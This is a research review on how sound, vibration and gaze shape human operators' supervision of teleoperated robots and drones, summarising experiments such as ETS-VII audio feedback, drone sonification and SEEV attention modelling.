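A control station can generate machine sound from telemetry, the measurements a robot sends back, without using a microphone. This is a form of sonification, continuous sound that changes with a measured quantity. Japan's Engineering Test Satellite VII (ETS-VII), launched in 1997, is a clear example because sound does not travel through space. Operators on the ground used the satellite's robot arm to practise assembling an antenna. Nagai, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2002), in *Audio feedback system for teleoperation experiments on engineering test satellite VII*, describe the project as the first to use sound in operating a space robot.

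The arm's operators had to read numbers, status displays, a computer simulation and camera images under time pressure. In *Audio feedback system for engineering test satellite VII*, Nagai, Kimura and colleagues (1999) moved some of this information to headphones. Recorded voices announced status changes, and the pitch of a motor noise changed with the force on the arm.

The developers' patent, *Robot-arm telemanipulating system presenting auditory information* (Nagai, Tsuchiya and Kimura), describes how a computer measured the force and the twisting force on the arm's hand, expressed each as a fraction of its permitted maximum, and used the larger fraction to set the pitch of a recorded motor noise. In the patent's example, the limit was 20 newtons. The pitch rose gently up to 13 newtons and more steeply above that, so changes were easiest to hear as the load became dangerous. A low motor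 sound also played whenever the arm was active, even with no load, so an operator who expected the hum could notice when it stopped.

Because one pitch represented both measurements, an operator could hear that the load was rising but not whether the arm was pushing too hard or twisting. The sound was also delayed. In one experiment with the arm in November 1999, signals took six to seven seconds to travel to the satellite and back. A rising pitch could warn an operator to stop pressing, but it came too late to prevent a sudden knock.

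*Evaluation of audio feedback system for Engineering Test Satellite VII* (1999) assessed the system mainly by recording where operators looked. An operator with sound spent time on the camera images and the simulator, while an operator without it spent time on the telemetry display. This difference would be expected if sound gave operators some of the information they otherwise had to read as numbers.

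Nagai, Kimura and Tsuchiya (2001), in *Comparison between the astronaut and standard operators as telemetry monitor*, studied one astronaut and two other operators. Without sound, the two operators' eyes rested longer on each point, but the astronaut's did not. Longer pauses often mean that information is harder to take in, so the sound may have helped the less specialised operators most. With only three people, however, the difference could reflect individual variation rather than expertise.

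Kimura, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2000), in *Teleoperation Techniques for Assembling an Antenna by using Space Robots*, report that audio feedback significantly improved efficiency and reduced risk. The eye-tracking results support a narrower conclusion, that sound lets operators spend more time looking at the camera views. An operator who watches the arm for longer has a better chance of noticing a fault, but the eye movements don't show whether these operators noticed more faults.

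### Engine speed as pitch, tilt as vibration

A Canadian project produced stronger evidence on detection. In *Baseline and Multimodal UAV GCS Interface Design*, Giang, Masnavi and colleagues (2011) developed two displays for an operator watching a large military drone land itself. One was a synthetic propeller sound that followed engine speed. The other was a vest that vibrated when the drone's attitude (its roll, pitch and heading) was too far from correct.

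Giang and colleagues considered having the vest show each of the three angles separately, but chose a single measure of total upset because they worried about overloading the operator. In one version, eight small vibrating motors sat in a column along the front or back of the body, and more of them switched on as the upset grew. The wearer would know roughly how serious the problem was, then look at the screen to identify it.

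In the first of two experiments, participants flew a short simulated mission, watched for critical events while doing a second task, and landed, sometimes in strong turbulence. *Multimodal displays for enhancing performance in a supervisory monitoring task* (2013) reports that participants reacted significantly faster to engine-speed events with the sound than with a visual display alone. Using the vibration to warn of attitude upsets brought no benefit.

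The second experiment included people with and without flying experience, who again had a second task, which took some of their visual attention. *Multisensory Cues for Encoding Urgency of System Hazards* (2019) found that mapping engine speed to pitch improved hazard detection in both groups, and that vibration again did not help. This adds to Williams's result, which came from engine noise combined with an alarm, because here the sound itself conveyed engine speed.

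Both experiments found engine sound better than a visual-only display, but neither compared it with a well-designed alarm. The later study also concludes that sonification can make a hazard seem more urgent and lead people to comply with warnings more often. If so, part of the gain may come from operators needing less evidence before they respond, and they might also react more often when nothing is wrong.

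Vibration may have failed where sound succeeded because the vest repeated what operators could already see. When a drone tilts, the whole camera picture tilts with it, while a change in engine speed may change only a few digits on the screen. Another possibility is that a single measure of upset gave operators too little to act on, so they had to look at the screen anyway. Giang and colleagues had anticipated this second problem.

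Vibration has worked better for people who were flying the drone themselves. Giang and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Aretz and colleagues in which people learned to land well more quickly when a vibrating vest indicated how far they were above or below the correct landing path. In a 2000 experiment by Draper and colleagues, summarised by Williams, a one-second joystick vibration at the start of turbulence alerted pilots better than the shaking picture alone or the picture with a tone. Vibration may be more useful to teleoperators than to supervisors because teleoperators have their hands on the controls and can correct an error as they feel it. This is only a guess, since the two kinds of experiment differ in many other ways.

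### Contact in assembly

Sound looks useful for remote assembly because contact is hard to judge from video. A part may click when it slides into place, or scrape or strain the motor if it jams. A microphone or vibration sensor near the gripper could pick up these events, and the operator could hear them through a speaker or feel them through the controls.

Sound can also substitute for a force sensor. *Touching the Sound* (Russo, 2023) proposes using audible features to produce force feedback where ordinary force sensors will not fit. The operator would feel this feedback as resistance in the controls. This could suit a slim tool deep inside a machine, provided that the useful noise can be distinguished from the machine's other sounds.

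There is better evidence that information about force helps, however it reaches the operator. Tang and colleagues found in 2009 that estimated force feedback through an excavator's joystick reduced both the force people applied and the time they spent in contact while moving blocks. This doesn't show that the sound of contact would have had the same effect, because a force display conveys how hard the machine is pushing, while a knock indicates that contact has happened and perhaps what the machine hit.

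Operators of the ETS-VII system could hear changes in load during assembly through synthetic motor noise, but its pitch could not reproduce the click of a latch closing, so they needed a recorded voice for changes of status. Sound generated from telemetry contains only what a sensor measured and a designer chose to include. A live microphone may pick up the rattle of a loose bolt while the synthetic motor noise still sounds normal.

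### Sound from the cab

A driver on board a train can hear wheels slipping on wet rails or a brake dragging. A car driver can hear a siren around a corner, a tyre thumping or gravel under the wheels. Remote drivers hear these sounds only if the vehicle transmits them, and the drone experiments give some reason to think they would be worse off without them. Those experiments are relevant because slipping wheels, like a failing engine, change a continuous sound while the driver is likely to be looking elsewhere.

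Cab sound might also help remote drivers judge speed, because road and wind noise get louder as the car goes faster. But the noise also depends on the road surface, so a car moving from rough concrete to smooth asphalt could seem to slow down even if its speed hadn't changed.

These arguments justify running the experiment, but they are not experimental results. A convincing test would compare drivers with and without cab sound, include faults that are audible but hard to see, and count false alarms as well as detections. It would also need some silent faults, to check that drivers had not come to rely too heavily on sound.

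### What sound costs

Sending a robot's sound to its operator takes relatively little bandwidth. A good-quality compressed audio stream needs about 128 kilobits per second, or roughly 2 to 4 percent of a mobile link carrying 3 to 8 megabits per second. The control station can also recreate the engine sound from telemetry, which needs far less. A 16-bit engine-speed reading sent 20 times a second takes 320 bits per second, one four-hundredth of the audio stream. On a weak link, recreated sound may be the only practical choice.

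Noise is harder to avoid. Williams puts the sound level in a small propeller plane at 70 to 90 decibels and notes that pilots suffer more hearing loss than other people. Remote operators aren't exposed to this noise, and there is no reason to play it to them at full volume. Even quiet sound can mask speech, which matters to anyone who talks to passengers or colleagues. Matheson (2013), in *Auditory Interface Design to Support Rover Tele-Operation*, studied sonification for rover operators with speech in the background.

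Listening gets harder as the number of robots grows. An operator can easily follow the sound of one engine, but the sounds of 50 would merge and could hide a single failing motor. A station could play only the selected robot's sound, but that would give up the main advantage of hearing, because the operator would again have to choose the right robot before noticing the fault.

Fatigue is mostly untested. Williams's flights lasted 40 minutes, while many operators work eight-hour shifts. Giang and colleagues warn that people eventually stop paying attention to almost any continuous vibration, and recommend leaving the vest still when nothing is wrong. That advice doesn't work for an engine sound, because operators need to hear the normal note to notice a change. The most useful new experiment would probably test whether a change of pitch still attracts attention in the seventh hour of a shift.

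Many faults make no distinctive sound. A drone flying on the wrong heading sounds normal, and so does an arm that smoothly picks up the wrong cup. An operator who has learned to trust a steady hum may take it as a sign that everything is fine, although it shows only that the motor is working.

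## Do alert tones and other designed sounds help?

Designers can also add artificial sounds to a robot, such as a beep when it leaves its route or a voice naming the robot that has stopped. The best evidence that this helps comes from a continuous sound that changed with how far a drone had drifted off course. It made operators react faster but interfered with other warnings. In most other experiments, people liked some of the sounds but did not perform measurably better.

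### Sight and hearing as separate resources

The usual argument for adding sound rests on multiple resource theory, which holds that two tasks interfere less when they draw on different mental resources. Wickens (2008), in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, separates these resources along four dimensions:

- Stage: perceiving and thinking use different resources from choosing and carrying out a response.
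- Code: spatial information uses different resources from words.
- Sense: sight uses different resources from hearing.
- Type of vision: focal vision reads and recognises things, while ambient vision picks up movement and orientation across the whole visual field.

In a simple version of the model, each task scores 0 if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. Each dimension on which the tasks overlap adds another point:

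interference = demand of task A + demand of task B + number of overlaps

The total runs from 0 to 8. Suppose an operator is watching a gripper approach a cup when a text warning appears about another robot. If both tasks are easy, together they contribute 2 points. One task is spatial and the other verbal, but both require perception, sight and focal vision, so the overlaps add 3 points, for a total of 5. If a voice speaks the warning instead, the tasks share only perception, and the total falls to 3.

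Horrey and Wickens compared the predictions of a similar version of the model with results from a driving simulator, covering nine combinations of road and in-car task. The model accounted for 98 percent of the variance in how much the in-car task disrupted responses to hazards. It predicted lane-keeping poorly, partly because drivers prioritized steering over other things.

Wickens stresses that the theory matters mainly when people are overloaded. An operator with attention to spare can read the warning and still watch the gripper. Sound may still help by reaching them when they are looking elsewhere, but that benefit doesn't depend on separate resources. Sound can also pull attention away from something more important, a problem Wickens lists as unsolved by the theory.

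### A wind sound for drones that drift off course

A discrete alert is a short signal that plays once when something crosses a threshold. Sonification plays continuously, as in a hospital pulse oximeter, where the pitch of the beeps follows the oxygen level in a patient's blood. Donmez, Cummings and Graham compared the two in *Auditory Decision Aiding in Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, a late-2000s study of 39 US military personnel, none of them drone operators.

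Each participant supervised one simulated drone in one session and four in another, arming the drones and firing at targets along planned routes. When wind pushed a drone off course, the participant had to reset its navigation. When a drone fell behind schedule, the participant had to skip a target or ask for a delay. Every session contained four course deviations and four late arrivals, so participants supervising four drones had to divide their attention more widely but had no more problems to solve. Participants also clicked a button whenever they heard the word "push" in radio chatter, about every 27 seconds.

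The screen showed both kinds of problem, and headphones added one of two sounds for each.

| Problem | Discrete alert | Sonification |
|---|---|---|
| Drone off course | One 1,000-hertz beep, about 8 milliseconds long | A noise like wind in an open-topped car, growing stronger as the drone drifted |
| Drone running late | One 415-hertz beep, about 18 milliseconds long | An organ-like chord that changed when the drone was going to be late, with a different chord for each of three target priorities |

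Each group of nine or ten people heard one of the four possible combinations. When there were four drones, the wind sound followed the one furthest off course.

The wind sound cut the average reaction time to a course deviation by 1.9 seconds, or 19 percent, compared with the beep. That implies a fall from about 10 seconds to about 8. Participants missed only 9 of the 312 deviations across all the groups, so the gain was in speed. Donmez and colleagues do not report how often people reset a drone that was still on course, so a greater readiness to reset could explain part of the faster reaction.

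With four drones, people who heard the wind sound also took significantly longer to deal with a late drone than people who heard the course beep. There was no difference with one drone. Nobody missed a late arrival.

The slowest responses came from people who had the wind sound together with the late-arrival beep. This suggests that the wind sound masked the beep, making it hard to hear. An 18-millisecond pure tone is easy to mask because it has no overtones, rhythm or repetition to make it stand out. Donmez and colleagues modelled their beeps on those in the ground station of the US Army's Shadow drone, and 66 percent of the people who had a beep complained that it was hard to distinguish from background noise. A longer, repeated alarm might have narrowed the 1.9-second gap as well.

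Masking does not easily explain why the slowdown appeared only with four drones, because the wind could cover a beep just as well with one drone. Donmez and colleagues suggest that continuous sound may interfere when people have to divide their attention widely. They also point out that the continuous sound did not identify the drone in trouble, so participants had to search for it. The beep did not identify the drone either, so the cause remains uncertain.

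Neither the NASA-TLX ratings nor the radio task showed any difference in workload between the sounds. Ten percent of the people who had the wind sound wanted it switched off for most of the mission. All the complaints about it came from people who also had the chord, so the problem may have been hearing two continuous sounds at once.

### Why the wind helped and the chord did not

Replacing the late-arrival beep with a chord brought no benefit, probably because the chord, unlike the wind sound, gave no advance notice. A drone counted as off course only when its icon no longer touched the route line on the map, and the off-course beep sounded at that moment. The wind sound had already been growing stronger as the drone drifted, so a listener could foresee the deviation, which is the third level of situation awareness. The chord stayed the same until the software predicted a late arrival and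 then jumped to another chord, which gave the listener little more than a beep would have.

Donmez and colleagues add that a sound with only a few states may attract less attention than one that changes continuously. They chose not to vary the chord with how late a drone was, because operators care about whether it will miss its slot, not by how much.

This comparison is confounded because the wind and the chord sounded different and signalled different problems, and a late arrival needed a more complicated response than a course deviation. A better experiment would use the same deviations throughout and compare a smoothly changing wind, a wind that jumps between three strengths, and a beep that sounds earlier. The early beep would give some of the same advance warning but cause more false alarms. If it worked as well as the smoothly changing wind, the benefit would come from the timing rather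 than the continuous sound.

Results from other kinds of monitoring are mixed. Donmez and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment in which Watson and Sanderson asked people to monitor a patient's breathing while doing arithmetic. Adding sound to a visual display improved their arithmetic but made no difference to their monitoring. In a 2001 experiment by Pacey and MacGregor, sound seemed to help people keep track of file downloads but interfered more with their other task, typing poems.

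### Spoken phrases and symbolic sounds

An alert for a fleet has to tell the operator which robot needs help and why. In *Examining Audio Communication Mechanisms for Supervising Fleets of Agricultural Robots*, Kamboj, Ji and Driggs-Campbell (2022) tested three ways to do this with 13 people from a university. Each participant supervised five simulated farm robots, which stopped 15 times per session because they had hit the crops, met an obstacle or needed someone to come to the field. After each stop, the participant chose a robot, learned what was wrong and spoke a command such as "navigate around". Between stops, participants worked on word-search puzzles, which kept their eyes off the screen.

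In one session a voice spoke short phrases ("Error at red"), and in another it spoke full sentences. A third session used earcons, symbolic sounds whose meanings participants had to learn. A siren meant the red robot, a splash the blue one and a taxi horn the yellow one, and then one, two or three coin sounds indicated the type of failure. The remaining session had no sound, and participants had to look up to check.

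| Sound (Kamboj and colleagues) | Ease of fixing errors, out of 7 | How overwhelming, out of 7 | Average rank (1 is best) | Puzzle words found per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 4.62 | 3.77 | 1.44 |
| Symbolic sounds | 5.54 | 2.62 | 2.23 | 1.49 |
| Full sentences | 5.85 | 3.00 | 2.62 | 1.56 |
| Short phrases | 6.54 | 1.85 | 1.38 | 1.73 |

The 13 participants in Kamboj and colleagues' study clearly preferred short phrases to the other sounds, and any sound to silence. They found 20 percent more words in a puzzle with phrases than in silence, but the differences in word count were far from significant (p = 0.78). Kamboj and colleagues write that sound improved productivity, but puzzle scores from so few people do not establish that. They also did not report how quickly participants noticed a failure, which would matter more to a farmer.

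Speech got good ratings even though, according to multiple resource theory, it should compete with a verbal task like a word search. The low ratings for full sentences may be partly due to the speech recogniser. Participants often answered before the voice had finished and had to repeat themselves because the system had not registered the command.

With the symbolic sounds, participants usually checked a printed key for the first few failures, then remembered the meanings. That is manageable for five robots, but the operators in Manila who watch up to 50 shop robots could hardly learn 50 different sounds. A spoken alert could state the robot's number instead.

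### Geiger clicks and other familiar sounds

Designers can reduce how much people have to learn by using familiar sounds. Bremner, Mitchell and McIntosh tested this in *The impact of data sonification in virtual reality robot teleoperation* (2022), with a task based on work at Sellafield, a British nuclear site where operators use remotely controlled arms. In virtual reality, 40 people used a simulated arm to move three objects while avoiding obstacles and invisible radiation. Each did the job once with visual gauges for radiation, distance to the nearest obstacle and load on the arm, and once with sounds instead.

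Half the participants heard familiar sounds: a Geiger counter for radiation, a parking sensor for distance and a straining motor for load. The other half heard abstract sounds: a whine over slow clicks, musical chimes, and a whirr with a beat. Workload on the NASA-TLX fell from 12.5 to 11.8 when familiar sounds replaced the gauges, and rose from 11.3 to 13.3 when abstract sounds did. The difference between the two changes was barely significant (p = 0.049). Neither set of sounds significantly affected completion time, collisions or radiation exposure.

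This is weak evidence for familiar sounds. Bremner and colleagues ran 42 significance tests on 14 measures, and three results fell below 0.05, when about two would by chance even if the sounds had no effect. The other two significant results were higher stress and frustration in the group with abstract sounds. But that group also rated both higher after the trial with gauges and no sounds, so the sounds may not have been the cause.

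A preliminary test suggests why abstract sounds might take more effort. Bremner and colleagues played draft versions of the sounds to 40 people online. About 80 percent could tell whether the value was rising or falling overall, but only 14 percent recognised the radiation sound as radiation. Most thought it indicated distance, and the sound designer then used it for distance.

In *The Ballad of the Bots*, Simmons, Bremner and colleagues (2024) followed this with a study in which 50 people supervised four simulated robots exploring a nuclear chamber. Participants used sound to find radiation, heat and flammable gas, and labelled the dangerous objects. One group heard sounds meant to resemble the hazards, including Geiger clicks for radiation and a noise like gas flowing through a pipe. The other group heard types of sound common in earlier research, such as a tone that rose in pitch with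 radiation and a pulsing hiss for gas.

This time the hazard-like sounds were rated as more mentally demanding (69 versus 54), although overall workload did not differ significantly. This does not directly contradict the 2022 experiment, because the comparison group heard established mappings rather than sounds invented for the purpose.

Ratings of individual sounds are more informative. Participants rated the Geiger clicks easier to identify than the rising tone (4.7 against 3.9 out of 5), but the pipe noise harder to identify than the pulsing hiss (3.1 against 4.5). In a separate online test, listeners tried to locate each hazard's peak, which lay between −1 and +1. Their average error was 0.18 with the Geiger clicks and 0.41 with the pipe noise. Many people have heard a Geiger counter, at least in films, but few have learned to judge the density of a gas by ear. Familiarity seems to help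 only when listeners already know what a sound means, and it isn't enough for the sound to make sense to its designer.

Simmons and colleagues also had to keep sounds from masking one another. Hazard sounds from several robots quickly became congested, so the system played them for only one robot at a time. When an urgent alert sounded, the software turned everything else down instead of making the alert louder. Even so, 58 percent of the people who heard hazard-like sounds and 77 percent of those who heard standard mappings would not have been happy to hear them all day at work.

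### Could an 11-person experiment have found a gain?

*Investigation of Multiple Resource Theory Design Principles on Robot Teleoperation* (Han, Norton and colleagues, 2021) tested multiple resource theory and found no significant benefit from applying it. Eleven people, eight of them first responders, drove a robot through a 92-square-metre course to find four hidden threats. A targeting system pointed to nearby threats with either a yellow line on the screen or a ping in stereo headphones. Every 30 seconds, participants also had to memorise and repeat five directions, which they either read or heard.

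Han and colleagues had every participant try all four combinations of sight and sound. The theory predicts that people do best when one task uses sight and the other hearing, but they found no significant differences between pairs of conditions in workload, search time, collisions or threats found. They doubt the theory is a good guide to presenting regular information over longer periods, but conclude that sound may still suit occasional alerts.

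The experiment could easily have missed a useful gain. With 11 people each serving as their own comparison, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was about 0.94 standard deviations or larger. An effect of half a standard deviation, conventionally called medium, would reach significance only about a third of the time. The number of threats found was an especially poor measure because most people found all four in every condition. On the memory task, the proportion of correct inputs differed across the four conditions overall (p = 0.044), but no pair of conditions differed significantly after a correction for multiple tests.

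The theory predicts a difference when people are overloaded, and the participants may also not have been. Han and colleagues told them to give the memory task the lowest priority. One person ignored it when both tasks were on the screen, possibly because of overload. Three others typically did it faster when they heard it, and one did it better when it was on the screen, so the average may hide gains for some people. The experiment is evidence against a very large average benefit, but a moderate one remains possible.

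### Vibration instead of sound

Vibration can also alert operators without requiring them to look, and unlike sound, it does not compete with speech. Wickens left open whether touch belongs in the theory. *Multi-modal Interruptions on Primary Task* describes a 2016 experiment by Scerra and Brill in which people did a counting task by touch and a second task by sight, hearing or touch at the same time. The results supported treating touch as a separate resource.

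Graves, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Lightweight Contact Feedback in Dual-Operator Collaborative Humanoid Teleoperation*, compared vibration with sound for telling operators about contact. In 16 pairs of participants, most of them new to operating robots, each person controlled one humanoid through a headset. The two robots together lifted a plastic crate, turned it over and put it back. Each pair attempted the task twice with video alone, twice with added sound, twice with added vibration and twice with both.

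Sensors in the robots' hands registered which part was touching something and roughly how firmly. In the vibration condition, a glove buzzed on the operator's matching finger whenever the level of contact changed. In the sound condition, the palm and each finger had their own bell note:

frequency = 130.81 × 2^(7n/12) hertz

Here n runs from 0 for the palm to 5 for the little finger. Each step multiplies the frequency by about 1.5, so the notes range from 131 to 988 hertz. Firmer contact made a note louder and raised it by one or two octaves. Operators therefore had to recognise both the note and its octave, while contact on each robot rose to a new level more than once a second.

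All 32 operators ranked vibration above sound for effectiveness. Eighteen ranked vibration first, nine the combination, five video alone, and none sound. They rated how well they could tell which finger a cue referred to at 7.5 out of 10 for vibration and 4.2 for sound. One operator compared the bells to background music.

Despite these preferences, performance did not measurably improve. The median completion time was 55.6 seconds with video alone, 57.6 with vibration, 64.9 with sound and 62.5 with both. Neither these differences nor those in workload were significant, though Graves and colleagues estimate that they could have reliably detected only a difference of about 45 percent or more. Practice had a clearer effect, making the harder of the two crate turns about 19 percent faster with each successive condition.

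Partners could also talk to each other, which may have made contact cues less necessary. 29 percent of contact time involved parts of the robots other than the hands, and those parts had no touch sensors to trigger a cue. Vibration was much easier to understand than this set of bells, but it might not be easier than a simpler sound, such as one click when the robot first touches the crate.

Constant vibration can be a nuisance. In de Barros and Lindeman's 2013 study, *Performance Effects of Multi-sensory Displays in Virtual Teleoperation Environments*, 18 students searched for objects with a simulated rescue robot while wearing a belt with eight small motors. The motor facing an obstacle vibrated more strongly as the robot approached it. The vibration annoyed some students, and many ignored it except in narrow gaps or after they had hit something.

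Adding engine noise and a bump sound for collisions reduced collisions relative to the distance travelled. In their comments, the students mostly credited the bump sound. It played too late to prevent the collision that triggered it, so de Barros and Lindeman think the students used the first few bumps to learn how close an obstacle could look on camera before the robot hit it. Repeating the belt and engine information on the screen brought no further improvement, and some students found it distracting.

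### Which sound for which event?

Continuous sound works best for gradual changes that the operator can correct before they reach a limit, such as a drone's drift from its route. It helps little with sudden events. Donmez and colleagues suggest playing it only when workload is high or a problem is developing, which would also reduce fatigue and masking. The sound would then have to start early enough to still give the operator advance notice.

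A discrete alert suits a sudden event, such as a lost connection or a missed deadline. Han and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment in which army platoon leaders responded fastest to auditory alerts and slowest to visual ones. The alert should have overtones and a rhythm so that it stands out from other sounds. If missing it would be serious, it should repeat until the operator responds.

A short spoken phrase is probably the best alert when one robot in a fleet has stopped and the operator needs to know which one and why. Speech works less well for people who talk for much of their shift, such as robotaxi assistants on calls with passengers. A few symbolic sounds might work better for them, with the details on the screen. If an event already has a sound that most people recognise, as radiation does, designers should generally use it.

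Contact happens often during teleoperation, and the operator needs to know where it occurred. A brief vibration on the matching finger conveys the location more clearly than a musical code. A sound may be enough if the operator only needs to know that the robot has hit something.

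## Where do operators look, and what draws their gaze?

Operators can hear a sound while looking the wrong way, but most signs of trouble at a supervisor's desk are visual, so where they look matters. In eye-tracking experiments, people mostly look at whatever is active and relevant to their task. They pay less attention to still pictures, even ones that show something dangerous. They also miss a surprising amount of what is in front of them.

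### Fixations and gaze shifts

An operator's eyes rest on one spot for a fraction of a second (a fixation), then jump to another (a gaze shift, or saccade). Sharp vision is so narrow that an operator with six camera feeds sees detail in only one of them at a time. To analyse eye-tracking data, researchers divide the screen into areas of interest, such as a camera feed or a battery gauge, then measure how long the eyes stay in each area and how often they move from one area to another.

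A fixation shows only that the operator could have seen something. Li, Li and Lyu (2025), in *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware*, used gaze patterns to separate missed warnings that controllers never saw from those they saw without becoming aware of them. Software that used only eye movements recognised four types of detection with 80 percent precision, so gaze gives some evidence of noticing, though about one in five of the software's labels was wrong.

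### The SEEV model

The best-known model of where people look is SEEV, which stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into NASA software that simulates pilots and other operators. The model gives the probability of attending to an area of interest (AOI):

P(AOI) = s × S − ef × EF + ex × EX + v × V

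The capital letters describe the display, and the small letters are weights for how strongly each factor influences the operator.

- Salience (S) is how much an event stands out. Gore and colleagues rate it from 1, for a change with no increase in brightness, to 4, for flashing. An area with no event gets 0.
- Effort (EF) is the work of moving the eyes or head to the area. It equals the angle from the current point of gaze divided by 90 degrees, up to a maximum of 1.
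- Expectancy (EX) is how often the operator expects something to change there. An analyst rates it as none (0), low (0.333), moderate (0.666) or high (1).
- Value (V) is the importance of each task multiplied by the area's relevance to that task, added up over all the tasks.

Suppose an operator has two camera feeds, 30 degrees apart. In the first, a robot is stacking bottles, always moving and unlikely to hurt anyone. In the second, a robot has stopped with a heavy crate raised over a walkway. The operator has to prevent injuries (importance 0.8) and keep the shelves full (importance 0.2). Each feed is fully relevant to one of these tasks and irrelevant to the other. All four weights are 1. The operator is currently watching the bottles.

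| Term | Busy, harmless feed | Still, dangerous feed |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | 0 | 0 |
| Effort | 0 | 30/90 = 0.33 |
| Expectancy | 1 | 0 |
| Value | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Total | 0 − 0 + 1 + 0.2 = 1.20 | 0 − 0.33 + 0 + 0.8 = 0.47 |

The totals can exceed 1, so they are scores rather than probabilities. The bottles score much higher than the crate, although the crate matters four times as much. Putting the feeds side by side would remove nearly all the effort, but the crate would still score only about 0.8. With the feeds 30 degrees apart, the crate would score higher than the bottles only if the operator weighted value more than 2.2 times as heavily as the other factors.

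If the crate begins to slip, salience adds at least 1 to its score, raising it to at least 1.47, and the model predicts that the operator will look at it. A flashing border would add 4. The prediction for the slipping crate is probably too optimistic, since it assumes that a small movement 30 degrees from the point of gaze would attract the eyes at all.

The equation describes where people look. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) describes another version for where they should look, which leaves out salience and effort. It still includes how often new information arrives, so it may also give too little weight to a feed where nothing moves for an hour and then something falls. The *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook* (2022) applies the original equation to the control screens of small drones, as a step towards estimating situation awareness.

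### Tests of the model on pilots

SEEV has predicted pilots' scanning well. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) reports that it accounted for more than 90 percent of the variance in how pilots divided their looking time in light-aircraft simulations, and 75 percent in a Boeing 747 simulator. But an analyst chooses many of the ratings, which leaves some room to pick values that fit the data.

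The model is less well tested as a predictor of what people notice. Wickens and colleagues used an extended version in which simulated eyes make two fixations a second. If the eyes do not land on an event within 7.5 seconds, the event counts as missed. The researchers compared the model's predictions with pooled results from 25 simulator studies in which pilots met unexpected events, such as an aircraft on the runway. Pilots missed 32 percent of these events on average.

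Across six conditions, the predicted and actual miss rates correlated at 0.73, and every prediction was within 14 percentage points of the actual rate. But with only six data points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.97. Wickens and colleagues also chose the 7.5-second limit because it gave the best fit, and they acknowledge that they had no other firm basis for it.

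In the pooled results, pilots missed 50 percent of events outside the window that were the first surprise of the experiment, but only 23 percent of later ones. They missed 55 percent of first surprises outside when a cockpit display drew the planned route as a highway in the sky, compared with 33 percent without that display. A vivid three-dimensional map of a robot's surroundings could plausibly distract its operator from the camera feeds in the same way.

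These were all pilots, whose instruments stay in fixed places and mean the same thing on every flight. A camera feed can change from dull to urgent as the robot moves, so an analyst would find it harder to rate in advance.

### What draws gaze from one robot to another

Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, recorded gaze in a task closer to a robot supervisor's. Twelve people with no special training each watched eight minutes of recorded video of two robots at work. Each robot had ceiling, head and gripper cameras, for a total of six feeds. Four people watched robots in a kitchen, four in a living room, and four in a hallway where the robots were searching for a missing person. To keep the participants engaged, Zhou and colleagues told them to speak aloud to the robots.

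The researchers counted a gaze shift only if the eyes stayed at least 100 milliseconds on the feed they left and on the one they reached. For each activity, they then calculated how strongly it attracted gaze from the other robot:

attraction = share of gaze shifts arriving during the activity ÷ share of time the activity took up

If a robot spent 10 percent of the session gripping objects and received 20 percent of the shifts during that time, gripping would score 2. Fine arm and gripper movements and purposeful actions scored above 1, while driving around and standing idle scored below 1. Driving changes far more of the head camera's picture than closing a gripper does, so movement alone can't explain the result. People seem to have looked for movement that showed what the robot was trying to do.

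Participants then replayed some of their own gaze shifts and explained why they had left one feed and why they had looked at the other. They explained five to eight shifts unaided and five more with suggestions from a language model. When they ranked the influences on their gaze, six of the 12 put the robot's behaviour first, four put what was visible in the scene, and two put the task. Some shifts were deliberate checks on the other robot, while others were reactions, such as when one participant saw what looked like a large bottle appear at the top of the screen.

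Some participants realised they tended to look away once a scene became predictable. One grew bored when a robot got stuck, and started watching again when it seemed to have found a new object. Losing interest in a stuck robot is a bad habit for a supervisor, because that robot is often the one that needs help.

People agreed only modestly about which actions drew their gaze. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings). It was 0.24 across all 12 people and 0.54 to 0.70 among those who watched the same setting. W tends to be higher in small groups, which exaggerates this contrast. Converting W to the average correlation between two people's rankings gives about 0.17 for everyone and 0.39 to 0.60 within a setting. For individual movements, such as turning the wrist, the average correlation across all 12 was only about 0.06. The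 differences can't all be attributed to personal habits of looking, because no two people saw exactly the same combination of videos, and some talked constantly while others spoke only to give warnings.

The explanations are weaker evidence than the gaze recordings. Participants gave them after the session, when they knew what had happened next, and several doubted that they were remembering their real reasons. One was unsure whether the replay had helped or "makes me fake remember". Another said that concentrating on speaking made the reasons harder to recall. The language model's suggestions could also have influenced the answers. Zhou and colleagues seem right to treat the explanations as reasons that participants endorsed, not as proven causes. The study also had no planted faults, so it can't show whether people who looked in the right place would have caught one.

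In *Impact of Gaze-Based Interaction and Augmentation on Human-Robot Collaboration in Critical Tasks* (2025), people and high-priority items outside the immediate view also drew operators' head-gaze (the direction the head points).

### A robot arm on a simulated Moon

Gaze also changes when a robot takes over more of the work. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 people wearing virtual-reality headsets used a simulated arm on a lunar rover to pick up three rocks and put them on a platform, either anywhere on it or inside a ten-centimetre square.

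Each person guided the arm throughout with a joystick in one condition and used gaze assistance in the other. With gaze assistance, they looked at a rock, the display highlighted it, and they pressed a button to confirm. The arm then picked up the rock by itself, and the person used the same steps to choose where to put it. Gaze assistance changed the job from teleoperation to supervisory control, so the results reflect the arm's autonomy as well as the use of gaze to select targets.

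Participants did the task at three levels of monitoring demand. At the lowest level, there were no alerts. At the middle level, they heard "connection test" every 8 to 15 seconds and pressed either of two buttons. At the highest level, they heard "temperature high" or "oxygen low" and had to press the correct button for each.

| Measure (He and colleagues) | Joystick | Gaze assistance |
|---|---|---|
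| Time per rock | 47.7 s | 18.4 s |
| Gaze shifts per minute between rock, gripper and platform | 50.0 | 27.7 |
| Looking time on the gripper | 32% | 8% |
| Looking time on the platform | 20% | 39% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, out of 100) | 32.5 | 18.3 |
| Rocks placed inside the small square | 93.8% | 87.5% |

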